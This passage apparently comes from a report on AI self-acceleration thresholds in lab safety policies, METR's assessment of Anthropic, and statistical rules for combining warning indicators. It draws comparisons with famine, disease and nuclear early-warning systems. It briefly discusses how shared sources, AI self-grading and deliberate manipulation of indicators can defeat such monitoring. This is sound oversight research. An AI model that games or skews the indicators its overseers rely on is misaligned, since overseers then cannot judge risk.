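Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's responsible scaling officer and one of its founders, broadly agreed with METR in a post on X, which Brinsa quotes. He wrote that AI "is speeding up our research" but that the size of the effect was hard to determine. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to go faster. That is a serious reason, because publishing them could worsen the acceleration that the threshold is meant to detect. METR recorded the company's reason without endorsing it, and wrote that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be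 ideal".

### How Anthropic came to say yes

The company's formal answer appeared in the paperwork for its planned sale of shares. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which a US company files before it offers shares to the public, dates from 26 October. Zinner compared it with two later amendments:

| Date | What Anthropic told investors |
|---|---|
| 26 October | It might not identify a significant acceleration until after the event |
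| 2 November | It had already failed to identify one in time in the past, and it "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| 10 November | It had met the threshold |

Anthropic based the last statement on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed from current ones. The day before, it had written in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, that it did not consider the model to have met the threshold, though it was uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the system card's conclusion concerns a single model, while the later statement concerns where the company's research is heading.

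The words "observe or expect" in the policy made this possible. Zinner defends this wording because benchmark trends lag behind the research, so a company that waits for proof will make its safety decisions too late.

A forecast is harder to check than a measurement. Anthropic did not tell investors which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected from them, or when. METR saw forecasts of future models' metrics but could not publish them. Outsiders therefore know that the company thinks it has met the threshold, but they have little means of judging whether it is right.

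### What "twice as fast" depended on

To apply the rule, Anthropic and METR had to make several choices that its wording does not settle. Capability has no natural unit, so measuring the pace of progress requires a composite such as the AECI. The threshold concerns capabilities as a whole, but METR's evidence is strongest for tasks with clear answers. If AI has improved more slowly at open-ended work, the overall acceleration could be well below twofold.

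The measured acceleration depends on the baseline as well as the index. METR compared recent progress with the period from March 2024 to October 2025, but the policy defines the baseline as the fastest sustained progress without significant help from AI. Anthropic believed that the speedup in 2025 came mostly from other factors. If so, and if that faster pace had lasted for three model generations, it would have become the new baseline. If the new baseline were 1.3 times the old one, an acceleration of 1.9 would fall to about 1.5, with no change in the models or their scores.

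Whether progress has become twice as fast depends partly on the shape of the trend. When Epoch AI tested whether AI capabilities had accelerated, it fitted straight lines, lines with a bend, and several kinds of curve. A line with one bend has one slope before the bend and another after, so "twice as fast" has a clear meaning. On a curve that steepens continuously, the ratio of slopes depends on the two dates being compared.

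The last choice is how much of the speedup AI must cause. METR's rough figures are a doubled pace, with 80% due to AI. If the contributions simply add up, AI alone would have raised the pace to 1.8 times the baseline. That falls short of a rule requiring AI to double progress by itself, but it can meet Anthropic's rule, which only requires AI to plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling. Anthropic decides how much is substantial, though reasonable people can disagree about it.

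So the same evidence supported different answers. Mowshowitz quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who wrote after reading the November assessment that Anthropic appeared to have already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold. She was judging the position in November, while most of her colleagues' doubts concerned July. But on 10 November Anthropic was still unwilling to say that its current models showed the doubling.

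### Did the line work?

There is a good case that the threshold worked. Because Anthropic had named a number, METR could compare "less than a factor of 2" with the private figures and object that the public description was misleading. If the company had promised only to watch a range of indicators, it could have published them all without ever having to answer a yes-or-no question. Instead it gave an answer and changed it within three months, in a document that can make it liable under securities law if it misleads investors. The answer also came before the company had observed a doubling in its current models, as an early warning should.

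The disclosure looks less timely if Anthropic crossed the threshold by 15 July, as METR thought plausible, because the company then took almost four months to disclose it. At twice the old pace, progress made in that time would previously have taken nearly eight months. Zinner also found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page, so anyone who did not read the amended filing could have missed the news.

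Anthropic's response was also mild. It told investors that it was still assessing the data and "evaluating the implications" of meeting the threshold, although the policy already listed its planned measures. A bright line is supposed to settle the response in advance, but much of this response remained undecided. Anthropic had partly foreseen this difficulty, noting in the policy that it may be sensible to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds with less demanding responses. The threshold was more effective at making the company take a position than at helping outsiders judge whether that position was correct.

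### The thresholds at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI and Google DeepMind also set thresholds in their 2025 safety frameworks. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, published in April, has two levels for self-improvement. A model reaches "High" if, compared with 2024, its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. It reaches "Critical" if it can fully automate AI research. Evidence of this would be either a superhuman AI research scientist or a whole model generation's improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. At that level OpenAI would halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards.

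Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025 has one threshold for acceleration and another for automation. The acceleration threshold covers AI that substantially speeds up progress, for example to twice the 2020–2024 rate. The automation threshold covers AI that could do all the work of any Google team focused on improving AI, at a similar cost.

A roughly twofold acceleration, such as METR estimated for Anthropic, would fall far short of OpenAI's fivefold test but could meet Google DeepMind's. Google DeepMind's baseline uses fixed dates, so nobody has to decide which earlier period was free of AI help. But most of the baseline years came before the jump in April 2024 that Epoch AI linked to reasoning models. A laboratory could therefore nearly double the baseline rate with little help from AI, and the result would depend almost entirely on the judgement about whether AI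 caused the acceleration.

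## How can several signals be combined into one decision?

Anthropic's threshold depended on an estimate of 1.9, but other defensible analysis choices gave estimates between 1.1 and 2.9. A laboratory that tracks several indicators depends less on any one of them, but it needs a formula or procedure, called an aggregation rule, to turn the readings into one decision.

The choice of rule makes a large difference, as an invented example shows. Suppose a laboratory has five indicators, each of which passes its threshold before 80% of dangerous accelerations (a hit rate of 0.8) and in 10% of quiet quarters (a false alarm rate of 0.1). Suppose also that the indicators are independent, meaning that an error in one doesn't make an error in another more likely. This assumption is generous, and combining signals helps less without it.

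### Counting rules

An **OR rule** fires if any indicator passes its threshold. It misses a dangerous acceleration only if all five indicators miss it, so its hit rate is 1 − 0.2^5, or 0.9997. Its false alarm rate is 1 − 0.9^5, or 0.41. An **AND rule** fires only if all five indicators pass their thresholds. Its hit rate is 0.8^5, or 0.33, and its false alarm rate is 0.1^5, or 0.00001.

A **k-of-n rule** fires if at least k of the n indicators pass. If each passes with probability p, the rule fires with probability

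Σ (from j = k to n) C(n, j) × p^j × (1 − p)^(n − j)

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j indicators from n. Setting p to 0.8 gives the hit rate, and setting it to 0.1 gives the false alarm rate. For a 3-of-5 rule, the hit rate is 10 × 0.8^3 × 0.2^2 + 5 × 0.8^4 × 0.2 + 0.8^5, or 0.94.

| Rule | Hit rate | False alarm rate | Expected false alarms in 36 quiet quarters |
|---|---|---|---|
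| One indicator alone | 0.80 | 0.10 | 3.6 |
| Any one of five (OR) | 0.9997 | 0.41 | 14.7 |
| 2-of-5 | 0.993 | 0.081 | 2.9 |
| 3-of-5 | 0.94 | 0.009 | 0.3 |
| 4-of-5 | 0.74 | 0.0005 | 0.02 |
| All five (AND) | 0.33 | 0.00001 | 0.0004 |

The 2-of-5 and 3-of-5 rules both beat the single indicator on hits and on false alarms, which is the best argument for using several signals. OR and AND don't beat it on both, because OR gives a false alarm in about two out of five quiet quarters and AND misses two-thirds of real events. The choice between 2-of-5 and 3-of-5 depends on the action being triggered. The 2-of-5 rule misses far fewer events but gives nearly ten times as many false alarms, so it suits a confidential report better than a pause.

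Both extremes already appear in AI policy. Davidson's two warning signs form an OR rule. Anthropic's pace and cause conditions form an AND rule, so a laboratory can avoid Anthropic's "dramatic acceleration" threshold by not meeting just one of the conditions.

### Putting the readings on one scale

Counting treats a reading just over its threshold like one that is three times as high. A composite index keeps that information, but nobody can sensibly add a benchmark score to a share of computing power. The readings first need a common scale, a step that statisticians call normalisation. OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), written with the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, lists nine methods. Three are natural candidates for a trigger:

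- **z-score:** (reading − average) ÷ standard deviation
- **min-max:** (reading − lowest) ÷ (highest − lowest)
- **distance to a reference:** reading ÷ reference value, such as the threshold

Min-max scaling works badly for AI because the indicators keep reaching new highs. Suppose researcher uplift was 1.2, 1.5, 2 and then 3. The latest reading scores 1, the maximum. If uplift rises to 5 the next quarter, that reading also scores 1, and the earlier reading of 3 drops to 0.47. The index can't show that uplift has reached a new high. Z-scores have a similar problem if the laboratory keeps recalculating the average and standard deviation.

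Dividing each reading by a fixed threshold avoids this, but the result depends on how the laboratory expresses the reading. An uplift of 3x against a threshold of 2.5x gives a ratio of 1.2, but the same figures expressed as gains of 200% and 150% give 1.33. Counting rules don't have this problem, because the reading is over its threshold either way.

### Weighted sums and compensation

A **weighted sum** multiplies each normalised reading by a weight and adds the results:

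index = w1 × x1 + w2 × x2 + … + w5 × x5

The weights add up to 1. If each x is a reading divided by its threshold, the natural rule is to fire when the index reaches 1. Here is how the five indicators might look in two different quarters, with equal weights of 0.2:

| | Quarter A | Quarter B |
|---|---|---|
| Readings ÷ thresholds | 2.0, 0.8, 0.8, 0.8, 0.8 | 1.1, 1.1, 1.1, 0.5, 0.5 |
| 3-of-5 rule | 1 over, does not fire | 3 over, fires |
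| Weighted sum | 1.04, fires | 0.86, does not fire |
| Geometric mean | 0.96, does not fire | 0.80, does not fire |

In quarter A, one very high reading outweighs four low ones, and in quarter B, two very low readings cancel three that are over their thresholds. This is called compensation, and every weighted sum allows it. The OECD handbook points out that a weight in a sum is a rate of exchange between indicators, although people usually think of it as an indicator's importance. If one indicator has a weight of 0.4 and another has 0.2, a fall of one point in the first cancels a rise of two points in the second.

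Equal weights can still favor one ability. If three of the five indicators in an index are coding tests, coding ability makes up 60% of the index, whether or not anyone intended that.

The **geometric mean** multiplies the readings instead of adding them:

index = x1^w1 × x2^w2 × … × x5^w5

A geometric mean reduces compensation, the offsetting of low readings by high ones. With four readings at 0.8, the fifth must reach 2.44 to bring the geometric mean to 1, compared with 1.8 for the weighted sum. If any reading is zero, the index is zero. But the logarithm of the geometric mean is the ordinary average of the readings' logarithms, so compensation remains on that scale. Mariani, Ciommi and Recchioni (2024) make the same point about power means, the wider family that includes the geometric mean.

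Whether compensation is a fault depends on what the indicators measure. If a laboratory has two noisy estimates of researcher uplift, one high and one low, averaging them makes sense because the errors may cancel. But suppose one indicator measures whether AI can do research and another measures whether the laboratory lets it. A capable model doesn't speed up research if nobody uses it for that, so a high score on the first indicator shouldn't make up for a low score on the second. In such cases, the handbook recommends methods that don't allow compensation.

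### Adding up the evidence

Bayesian updating starts with an estimate of how likely danger is and adjusts it with each reading. The adjustment depends on the likelihood ratio, which is how much more often a reading occurs before a dangerous acceleration than in a quiet quarter. An indicator over its threshold has a ratio of 0.8 ÷ 0.1 = 8. One below its threshold has a ratio of 0.2 ÷ 0.9 = 0.22. If the indicators are independent, the ratios multiply, so their logarithms add:

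log(odds after the readings) = log(odds before) + sum of the log likelihood ratios

With logarithms to base 2, each indicator over its threshold adds 3 points and each one below subtracts 2.17. If one quarter in ten is dangerous, the starting odds are 1 to 9, or −3.17 points. With three indicators over and two below, the total is −3.17 + 9 − 4.34 = 1.49, which gives odds of about 2.8 to 1, or a 74% probability of danger. With two over, the probability is 7%, and with four it is 99%.

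With five equally good indicators, this is the same as counting how many pass. The method is more useful when the indicators differ in quality. An indicator with the same hit rate but a false alarm rate of 0.01 adds 6.3 points when it passes, more than two of the ordinary ones combined. The method also helps match the action to the evidence. A 7% chance of danger justifies a report if a miss is at least 13 times as bad as a needless report, but it would rarely justify a pause.

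The drawback is that someone has to estimate the base rate and the hit rates. If only 1 in 100 quarters is dangerous, the same three indicators give a probability of 20% instead of 74%. Nobody has measured hit rates for an intelligence explosion, because none has happened.

### Gates

In a **gated rule**, one indicator must pass before the others count. Suppose the laboratory makes one of its five indicators the gate and also requires any two of the other four. The hit rate is 0.8 × 0.973 = 0.78, and the false alarm rate is 0.1 × 0.052 = 0.005. This rule produces fewer false alarms than 3-of-5 but many more misses, because it cannot detect an event that the gate misses.

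A gate is therefore worth having only if it is much more reliable than the other indicators. If the gate has a hit rate of 0.99, the whole rule reaches 0.96 and beats the 3-of-5 rule on both counts. A good candidate would be something AI-driven acceleration requires, such as AI doing a substantial share of the research, provided the laboratory can measure it well.

### Odd readings, flicker and gaps

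Any of these rules can include a persistence requirement, such as two readings in a row. If errors in different quarters are independent, this cuts a single indicator's false alarm rate from 0.1 to 0.01, but it also cuts the hit rate from 0.8 to 0.64. Requiring two of the last three readings gives a false alarm rate of 0.03 and a hit rate of 0.90. Requiring two in a row weakens the 3-of-5 rule less than the single indicator, since its hit rate only falls from 0.94 to 0.89. In practice persistence helps less than these figures suggest, because a badly worded survey question will produce the same error next quarter. It also delays the decision, and if the pace of progress has doubled, waiting one more quarter allows half a year's worth of progress at the old pace.

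A trigger can also flicker on and off when the measurement stays close to the threshold. Suppose the progress rate in six successive quarters is 1.9, 2.05, 1.95, 2.1, 1.9 and 1.6 times the baseline. A trigger with a single threshold at 2 switches on, off, on and off again, although the rate has barely changed. A trigger that switches on at 2 and off at 1.7 comes on in the second quarter and stays on until the sixth. Engineers call this hysteresis, and thermostats use it for the same reason.

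Then there are gaps. If one of the five readings is missing, a 3-of-5 rule has to treat it somehow:

| Treatment of the missing reading | What the rule then needs | Hit rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count it as below the threshold | 3 of the other 4 | 0.82 | 0.004 |
| Count it as over the threshold | 2 of the other 4 | 0.97 | 0.05 |

A Bayesian sum can leave out a missing reading, but this is safe only if the reason it is missing has nothing to do with the danger. Statisticians describe data as "not missing at random" when a value affects whether it is missing. The handbook's example is income surveys, in which richer households are less likely to answer. It warns that no statistical test can detect when data are missing in this way.

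A laboratory might withhold a figure because it is alarming or only because it is commercially sensitive, and outsiders can't easily tell which. A sensible rule would leave out a reading lost to a technical fault but count a withheld one as over its threshold, at least where the resulting action is as mild as an inspection. Whoever writes the rule should settle this before any reading is missing, because afterwards both sides will know which treatment favours them.

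### Famine: an AND rule that fires late

Famine classification shows what happens when a rule waits for every signal. The Integrated Food Security Phase Classification (IPC) is a system that governments, UN agencies and charities use to rate hunger on a scale whose top level, Phase 5, is famine. FEWS NET (2024), a famine early warning network, gives three conditions for famine in an area:

- at least 20% of people face an extreme lack of food;
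- at least 30% of children under five are acutely malnourished;
- at least two people in every 10,000 die each day from starvation, or from malnutrition and disease.

The death rate is usually the last measure to cross its threshold. According to *Famine in Somalia* (2012), 16 surveys in southern Somalia in July 2011 found malnutrition above its threshold in 11 places, but the death rate above its threshold in only five. PRI (2013) reports that experts could not declare a famine until they had the death rates. One survey found six deaths per 10,000 people per day, a rate that would kill nearly 2% of a population in a month. The famine killed more than a quarter of a million people, and FSIN (2023), a network for food security data, reports that about 43% of the deaths came before conditions met the famine criteria.

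An AND rule can't trigger until its slowest indicator crosses its threshold, and here that indicator measures the harm itself. Defenders of the system reply that the classification isn't meant to be the first warning. Devex's *Are slow famine declarations costing lives* quotes the argument that donors should act earlier, and FSIN urges them not to wait, since death rates are already above normal in Phases 3 and 4. This is a fair defence of the measurement, but it doesn't justify a policy that reserves its main response for Phase 5.

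The IPC has partly relaxed the rule. According to Better World Campaign's *IPC Famine Factsheet* (2025), famine "with solid evidence" requires clear evidence of food shortage, malnutrition and deaths. International IDEA (2025) explains that the weaker category, famine "with reasonable evidence", requires clear evidence on only two thresholds if other evidence strongly suggests that conditions have also reached the third. This falls somewhere between 3-of-3 and 2-of-3. With indicators as good as those in the invented example, a full 2-of-3 rule would raise the hit rate from 0.51 to 0.90 and the false alarm rate from 0.001 to 0.03.

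### The 2025 Gaza determination

On 22 August 2025 the IPC Famine Review Committee (2025), a panel of independent experts, found famine with reasonable evidence in Gaza Governorate, despite missing data on two of the three conditions.

Food was the clearest. Analysts put 30% of households in the worst category, against a threshold of 20%.

Aid workers could not carry out the usual malnutrition surveys, which measure children's weight and height. They had only upper-arm circumference measurements, for which the IPC has a separate cut-off of 15%. Surveys elsewhere in the Middle East had found about half as much malnutrition with the arm measurement as with weight and height. In Gaza Governorate the arm figure had passed 15% and was doubling about every four weeks.

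COGAT (the Israeli body that coordinates civilian matters in Gaza) and Israel's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2025) accused the IPC of misusing the 15% threshold. The panel itself says that a figure above 15% is compatible with either Phase 4 or Phase 5, so it had to use other evidence to choose between them, which leaves room for dispute. But IPC analysts had relied on arm measurements in every Gaza analysis since October 2023, so they did not switch measures to reach this result.

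The panel's conclusion about deaths relied most heavily on inference, because no survey adequately covered the previous six weeks. Gaza's health ministry was attributing about six deaths a day to malnutrition, while the famine threshold is 200 a day per million people. The panel argued that the official count missed most of the deaths, because people were dying at home and because records listed only injuries as the cause when malnutrition had also contributed. Malnutrition was rising exponentially, and the panel inferred that deaths had passed the threshold too. It wrote that "absence of data should not be interpreted as an absence of mortality". There was little direct evidence, but a rule that required a direct count could never lead to a famine classification where war prevents surveys.

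The panel judged conditions in North Gaza to be similar or worse, but it left the area unclassified because it had the least data there and also lacked malnutrition data.

The IPC also makes forecasts, much as Anthropic's policy covers acceleration the company expects. The panel projected famine in two more governorates by the end of September. An earlier forecast shows how hard it is to score such warnings. In March 2024 the IPC warned that famine in Gaza was imminent, and CSIS's *Tracking Gaza's Descent into Famine* describes a surge of aid from May to August that brought some relief. If the warning prompted aid that prevented a famine, it would still count as a false alarm in a table of hits and misses.

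The panel also gave a reason for separate on and off thresholds. It feared that small, short-lived gains could lift conditions just out of the famine range and delay urgent action, while leaving people even more vulnerable to another collapse.

### Disease outbreaks: a 2-of-4 rule

The International Health Regulations, a binding agreement among nearly all countries, use a much looser rule. Their Annex 2 tells governments when to notify the World Health Organization (WHO) of an outbreak or other health threat. Hamblion (2023), in *IHR Operational Processes*, lists its four questions:

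- Does the event have a serious effect on public health?
- Is it unusual or surprising?
- Is there a real danger that it will spread to other countries?
- Is there a real danger that countries will restrict travel or trade because of it?

Two yes answers are enough to require a government to notify WHO. It must assess urgent events within 48 hours and notify WHO within 24 hours of that assessment. If there are fewer than two yes answers, PPHSN's *Proposed Draft Decision Instrument for Assessment of Public Health Emergencies* (2017) tells officials to reassess if more information becomes available.

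The rule also has an override, which is the opposite of a gate. Governments must report any case of smallpox, SARS, wild-type polio or a new subtype of human influenza without applying the 2-of-4 test. Other diseases, including cholera and Ebola, always go through the test. The 2024 amendments, whose text the Council of the European Union has published, add clusters of severe respiratory disease with an unknown cause to the events that officials must test.

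Edelstein, Heymann and colleagues (2012), in *Validity of International Health Regulations in Reporting Emerging Infectious Diseases*, tested the rule on 175 past events. An investigator answered the four questions using only what people knew at the time, and three experts then judged with hindsight which events had been of international concern. The rule would have flagged 44 of the 46 events that were of international concern, a hit rate of 96%, but also 80 of the 129 that were not, a false alarm rate of 62%.

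Four independent indicators as good as those in the invented example would give a 2-of-4 rule a hit rate of 97% and a false alarm rate of only 5%, so the counting rule itself does not explain the 62% false alarm rate. If the four answers were independent and equally unreliable, each question would have to get a mistaken yes for about 46% of the harmless events to produce that rate. Edelstein and colleagues blame vague wording. The investigator's answers matched the experts' 96% of the time on travel and trade restrictions, but only 50% of the time on seriousness. The study may overstate the problem, because in real use officials would discard the least worrying events before applying the test.

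Governments reported 4,861 events between 2007 and 2022, and WHO declared only seven international emergencies. That many false alarms are tolerable because the loose rule only triggers a notification, and experts then decide which cases need a stronger response.

Even a mild duty to report can meet resistance. Anema, Druyts and colleagues (2012) surveyed the offices responsible for notification in 133 countries for *Descriptive review and evaluation of the functioning of the International Health Regulations*. About 77% always or usually used Annex 2 of the regulations to assess possible emergencies, but 40% needed clearance from two or three people or offices before notifying WHO, which caused delays. Some feared that reporting early would attract needless media attention or lead to restrictions on trade and travel.

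Half of the offices wanted numerical thresholds for particular diseases. Such thresholds would probably reduce false alarms, but officials can only set them for diseases they already know. A vague question such as "is it unusual?" also covers new diseases.

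## What if all the signals come from the same source?

The 3-of-5 rule performed well partly because the invented example assumed that its five indicators err independently. Real signals of AI self-acceleration probably don't, because most come from inside a few companies, where the same data, models and people contribute to several signals. Because of this common-source dependence, five warnings may provide little more evidence than one.

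### Where the dependence comes from

Anthropic supplies almost all the evidence about its own progress, including staff surveys and the benchmark scores of unreleased models, and it controls what the public sees. Bot Mutiny reports that the company redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative and dropped a planned check of how it divides computing power between capabilities and safety. METR had not yet reached a conclusion on that question. When a company withdraws an indicator, every outside evaluator loses it at once.

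The company's models are another shared source. Claude writes most of Anthropic's code, does a growing share of its research, and grades the automation index. Suppose a new version produces longer, more polished work but no better research. Even if research was no faster, the amount of merged code would rise, staff might feel more productive, and the Claude model grading the index might give AI more credit.

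Staff can also share a mistaken belief. In a survey by METR (2026), people estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026. METR's own staff gave the lowest answers of any group. METR suspects they had in mind its earlier findings that people overestimate such gains. If what people have heard affects their answers, colleagues who hear the same things will tend to make the same error, and polling more of them won't remove it.

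METR is a common source because it interprets much of the evidence. Its November assessment of Anthropic and its review of the company's risk report came from the same investigation, so they are not independent opinions. For its September evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied mainly on material from Anthropic: scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview. Anthropic could also review and edit the text before METR approved it.

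METR disclosed that one member of the November team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without that conflict had checked this person's work. It also acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. It still disagreed publicly with Anthropic about the August report, so the dependence is far from total.

### How many independent signals are there?

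Averaging several indicators doesn't cancel the errors that they share. If n indicators have errors of the same typical size, and the average correlation between those errors is r, their average is as precise as the average of this many independent indicators:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Five indicators with a pairwise correlation of 0.6 carry about as much information as one and a half independent ones, since 5 / (1 + 4 × 0.6) = 1.47. Adding more indicators with the same correlation barely helps. Fifty would be equivalent to 1.64 independent indicators, and no number of them could exceed 1/0.6, or 1.67. Reducing the correlation to 0.2 would raise the original five to 2.8.

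Even a weak correlation between respondents' errors makes a large survey much less informative. If the errors of 130 employees had a correlation of 0.1, their answers would provide as much information as about nine independent answers.

The r in the formula is the correlation between errors, not between readings. Two good thermometers in the same room agree because they both measure the temperature, so their agreement is no reason to distrust them.

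### One fault, several alarms

Counting rules need a different calculation, which nuclear engineers developed for backup equipment. A plant may have several pumps for the same job so it can survive losing one, but a flood or a maintenance mistake can disable them all. *An Application of a Modified Beta Factor Method* (Shorthill, Bao and colleagues, 2022) describes such a common-cause failure as having two parts, a shared cause and a coupling mechanism that exposes several components to it. The paper is about software, where identical copies of a program can all fail because of the same bug.

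The beta-factor method assumes that a fraction β of each component's failures comes from a cause that disables every component. Suppose a plant has ten pumps, each with a 1% chance of failing. If they fail independently, the chance that all ten fail is 1 in 10^20. If just 1% of each pump's failures have a common cause, the chance is about 1 in 10,000.

The same method works for the five indicators, each with a false alarm rate of 0.1. Suppose half of that comes from one common cause. In 5% of quiet quarters, a shared fault pushes all five over their thresholds. In the other 95%, each has a 5.3% chance of a false alarm of its own, which keeps its total rate at 0.1. The combined rates are:

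- **3-of-5 rule:** 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.0013 = 0.051, up from 0.009
- **OR rule:** 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.237 = 0.275, down from 0.41

Misses work the same way. If half of each indicator's 0.2 miss rate has a common cause, all five miss 10% of dangerous accelerations together. Here are the results for every rule:

| Rule | Hit rate, independent | Hit rate, shared faults | False alarm rate, independent | False alarm rate, shared faults |
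|---|---|---|---|---|
| One indicator alone | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Any one of five (OR) | 0.9997 | 0.90 | 0.41 | 0.275 |
| 2-of-5 | 0.993 | 0.90 | 0.081 | 0.074 |
| 3-of-5 | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.009 | 0.051 |
| 4-of-5 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.0005 | 0.050 |
| All five (AND) | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.00001 | 0.050 |

The shared fault has opposite effects on the OR and 3-of-5 rules because it concentrates the same number of false alarms in fewer quarters. The five indicators together still average one false alarm every two quiet quarters, but many now occur in the same quarter. OR fires on a single false alarm, so it misfires less often when fewer quarters contain any. The 3-of-5 rule misfires more often because it needs three at once, which rarely happens by chance but happens every time the shared fault occurs.

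A shared source has the opposite effect on misses, hurting the OR rule and helping the AND rule. The OR rule misses an event only if all five indicators miss it, which was almost impossible before and now happens 10% of the time. The AND rule misses an event if even one indicator does, so it misses fewer events when the indicators tend to miss the same ones.

With these shared faults, no counting rule can have a false alarm rate below 5% or a hit rate above 90%. The 3-of-5 rule still beats a single indicator on both measures, so dependence weakens the case for using several signals but doesn't eliminate it. Dependence also makes the 2-of-5 rule less attractive, since that rule now catches hardly any more events than 3-of-5.

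Shared faults also make agreement between the indicators weaker evidence of danger. Suppose one quarter in ten is dangerous and all five indicators pass their thresholds. If the indicators are independent, the probability of danger is 99.97%. With the shared faults it is only 53%, because a common fault produces the same pattern. Four out of five passing would be much stronger evidence, since a fault that affects every indicator would have raised the fifth as well. Real faults rarely affect every indicator so uniformly, but a committee that sees all five pass should ask what else could have moved them.

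The method's weak point is estimating β. Nuclear analysts can estimate common-cause failures from operating records, but no comparable record exists of false alarms about AI self-acceleration, so the value of one half is only an illustration. Even if β were a tenth, the 3-of-5 rule's false alarm rate would nearly double, from 0.9% to 1.6%.

### How closely do AI benchmarks agree?

Benchmarks are the only type of signal with plenty of data on correlation. Epoch AI compared how pairs of benchmarks rank the same models and found a median correlation of 0.73. The median was 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and still 0.68 for pairs in different categories.

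Other studies differ on how well one general ability explains the scores. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that a single factor accounted for 75% of the variation across 10 benchmarks and 156 models. But *One Capability or Many* (2026) cites an analysis of 60 models on 44 benchmarks that found eight factors.

Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, uses a measure of how many separate dimensions a set of benchmarks has. It splits the variation in scores into uncorrelated components and calls the size of each one λ:

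effective dimensions = (sum of λ)² / (sum of λ²)

The effective number of independent signals in five benchmarks ranges from 1, if a single component accounts for all the variation, to 5, if all the components account for equal shares. Krakauer's figures for five common benchmarks and 19 models give about 1.2.

Part of this agreement comes from comparing old models with new ones. GPT-2, from 2019, ranks below a 2025 model on almost any test, so a sample that includes both will show high correlations. Krakauer also found that, on four benchmarks, one component explained 92% of the variation among models from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 64% from September 2024 onwards. That could mean models are becoming more specialised, although the later period had only four models.

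It isn't clear why the scores move together. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* offers two explanations. One deep ability may improve performance on everything, or developers may be working separately on many skills at the same time. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both cases. One hint of separate skills is a weaker second pattern in which Claude models do well on agentic tasks but less well on vision and advanced mathematics.

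A better training method or a larger budget could raise scores on many benchmarks at once, as the move to reasoning models may have done in 2024. If five benchmarks pass their trigger thresholds together, that should therefore count as roughly one sign that capabilities have improved, and it is weak evidence of the cause.

These correlations compare scores across models, so none of them can be used directly as r in the formula. For a trigger, r must measure how much errors in the estimated acceleration coincide, which could be more or less than the scores do. A low correlation also doesn't prove independence. *A Statistical Audit of Physical AI Benchmark Redundancy* (2026) found two visual benchmarks whose scores had almost no correlation. After removing the effect of general capability, the correlation was −0.36, so two opposing relationships had nearly cancelled out in the original figure.

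### What would make the signals more independent?

One remedy is to use data that the company doesn't control. Chip sales and electricity use give some evidence of how much computing power the industry has, and anyone can test public models. Chan and colleagues think third parties could also use public sources to estimate companies' research headcount and how they use their computing power.

Outside data would probably have missed much of the acceleration at Anthropic, though. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused it, so chip sales and power use might not have shown anything unusual. Mowshowitz points out that the public models were compatible with a single jump at Mythos Preview. Chip and power data are more useful for testing whether extra computing power, rather than AI doing the research, could plausibly explain an acceleration.

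Even a weak signal from an independent source can be more informative than another signal from the same source. Suppose all five indicators pass and the probability of danger is 53%. If a sixth indicator from the same source also passes, the probability is still about 50%. If the sixth instead comes from an independent source and is much less accurate, with a hit rate of 0.6 and a false alarm rate of 0.2, the probability rises to 77% when it passes.

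Another remedy is to have several evaluators. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists SecureBio and Accenture alongside METR and mentions early talks with others, including Hugging Face. Anthropic wants evaluators to hold no equity in the company they evaluate. It also plans to give evaluators from several organisations access comparable to that of its internal risk teams, and to have them monitor its published metrics.

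More evaluators would help with errors of judgement, such as a poor choice of baseline or too much trust in a survey, but they would not correct faulty data that they all share. If Anthropic's earlier benchmark scores were too low, a possibility that METR raised, three evaluators using them would all overestimate the acceleration. To avoid this, they would have to rerun the benchmarks on the old models themselves. METR ran a few tests of its own on Mythos 5.1 during ten working days of access, but only to supplement the company's information.

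The easiest remedy is to choose indicators that fail for different reasons, because combining metrics, as Chan and colleagues recommend, offsets their weaknesses only if those weaknesses differ. A staff survey and a count of merged code could both rise because people are enthusiastic about a new model. A controlled experiment on a fixed task would be less affected. Similarly, people or another company's model could regrade a sample of the automation index, so that a quirk of Claude's would not affect both the work and its grade. Deliberate manipulation is harder to deal with, because a company that wants to stay below a threshold can adjust several indicators to do so.

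### Do signals from different stages still help?

A defender of dashboards could reply that signals of self-acceleration ought to be correlated. If scores on tests of research ability, the share of work led by AI and the rate of progress all rise, that may be because the feedback loop is working. Treating all the correlation as error would discard good evidence.

This is right about correlation, but it requires a separate measurement for each stage, which Anthropic doesn't fully have. Its capability index measures how good the models are, and the growth of that index measures the rate of progress. A fault in the benchmarks could therefore distort the measurements at both ends of the chain, and errors in Claude's grading could distort those in the middle.

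The order in which signals change can help distinguish a real acceleration from a measurement fault that the signals share. A change in how a company grades its models would tend to move several readings at once, whereas a real acceleration should spread from one stage to the next. At Anthropic, the capability index began rising faster around October 2025, but AI still led less than 1% of the research in February 2026, so the growth in AI-led research came too late to have started the acceleration. That fits METR's view that other factors played a large part in the acceleration in late 2025, although AI may already have been helping with work that people led.

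## What do early warning models for financial crises teach?

Nobody has measured the hit rate of any indicator of AI self-acceleration, but economists have measured hit rates for indicators of financial crises since the 1990s. Later crises showed how well their models worked on events the designers had not seen. Bank regulators then linked one of these indicators to a requirement for banks, so finance also offers evidence of how officials respond when a trigger fires.

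### Signal extraction, step by step

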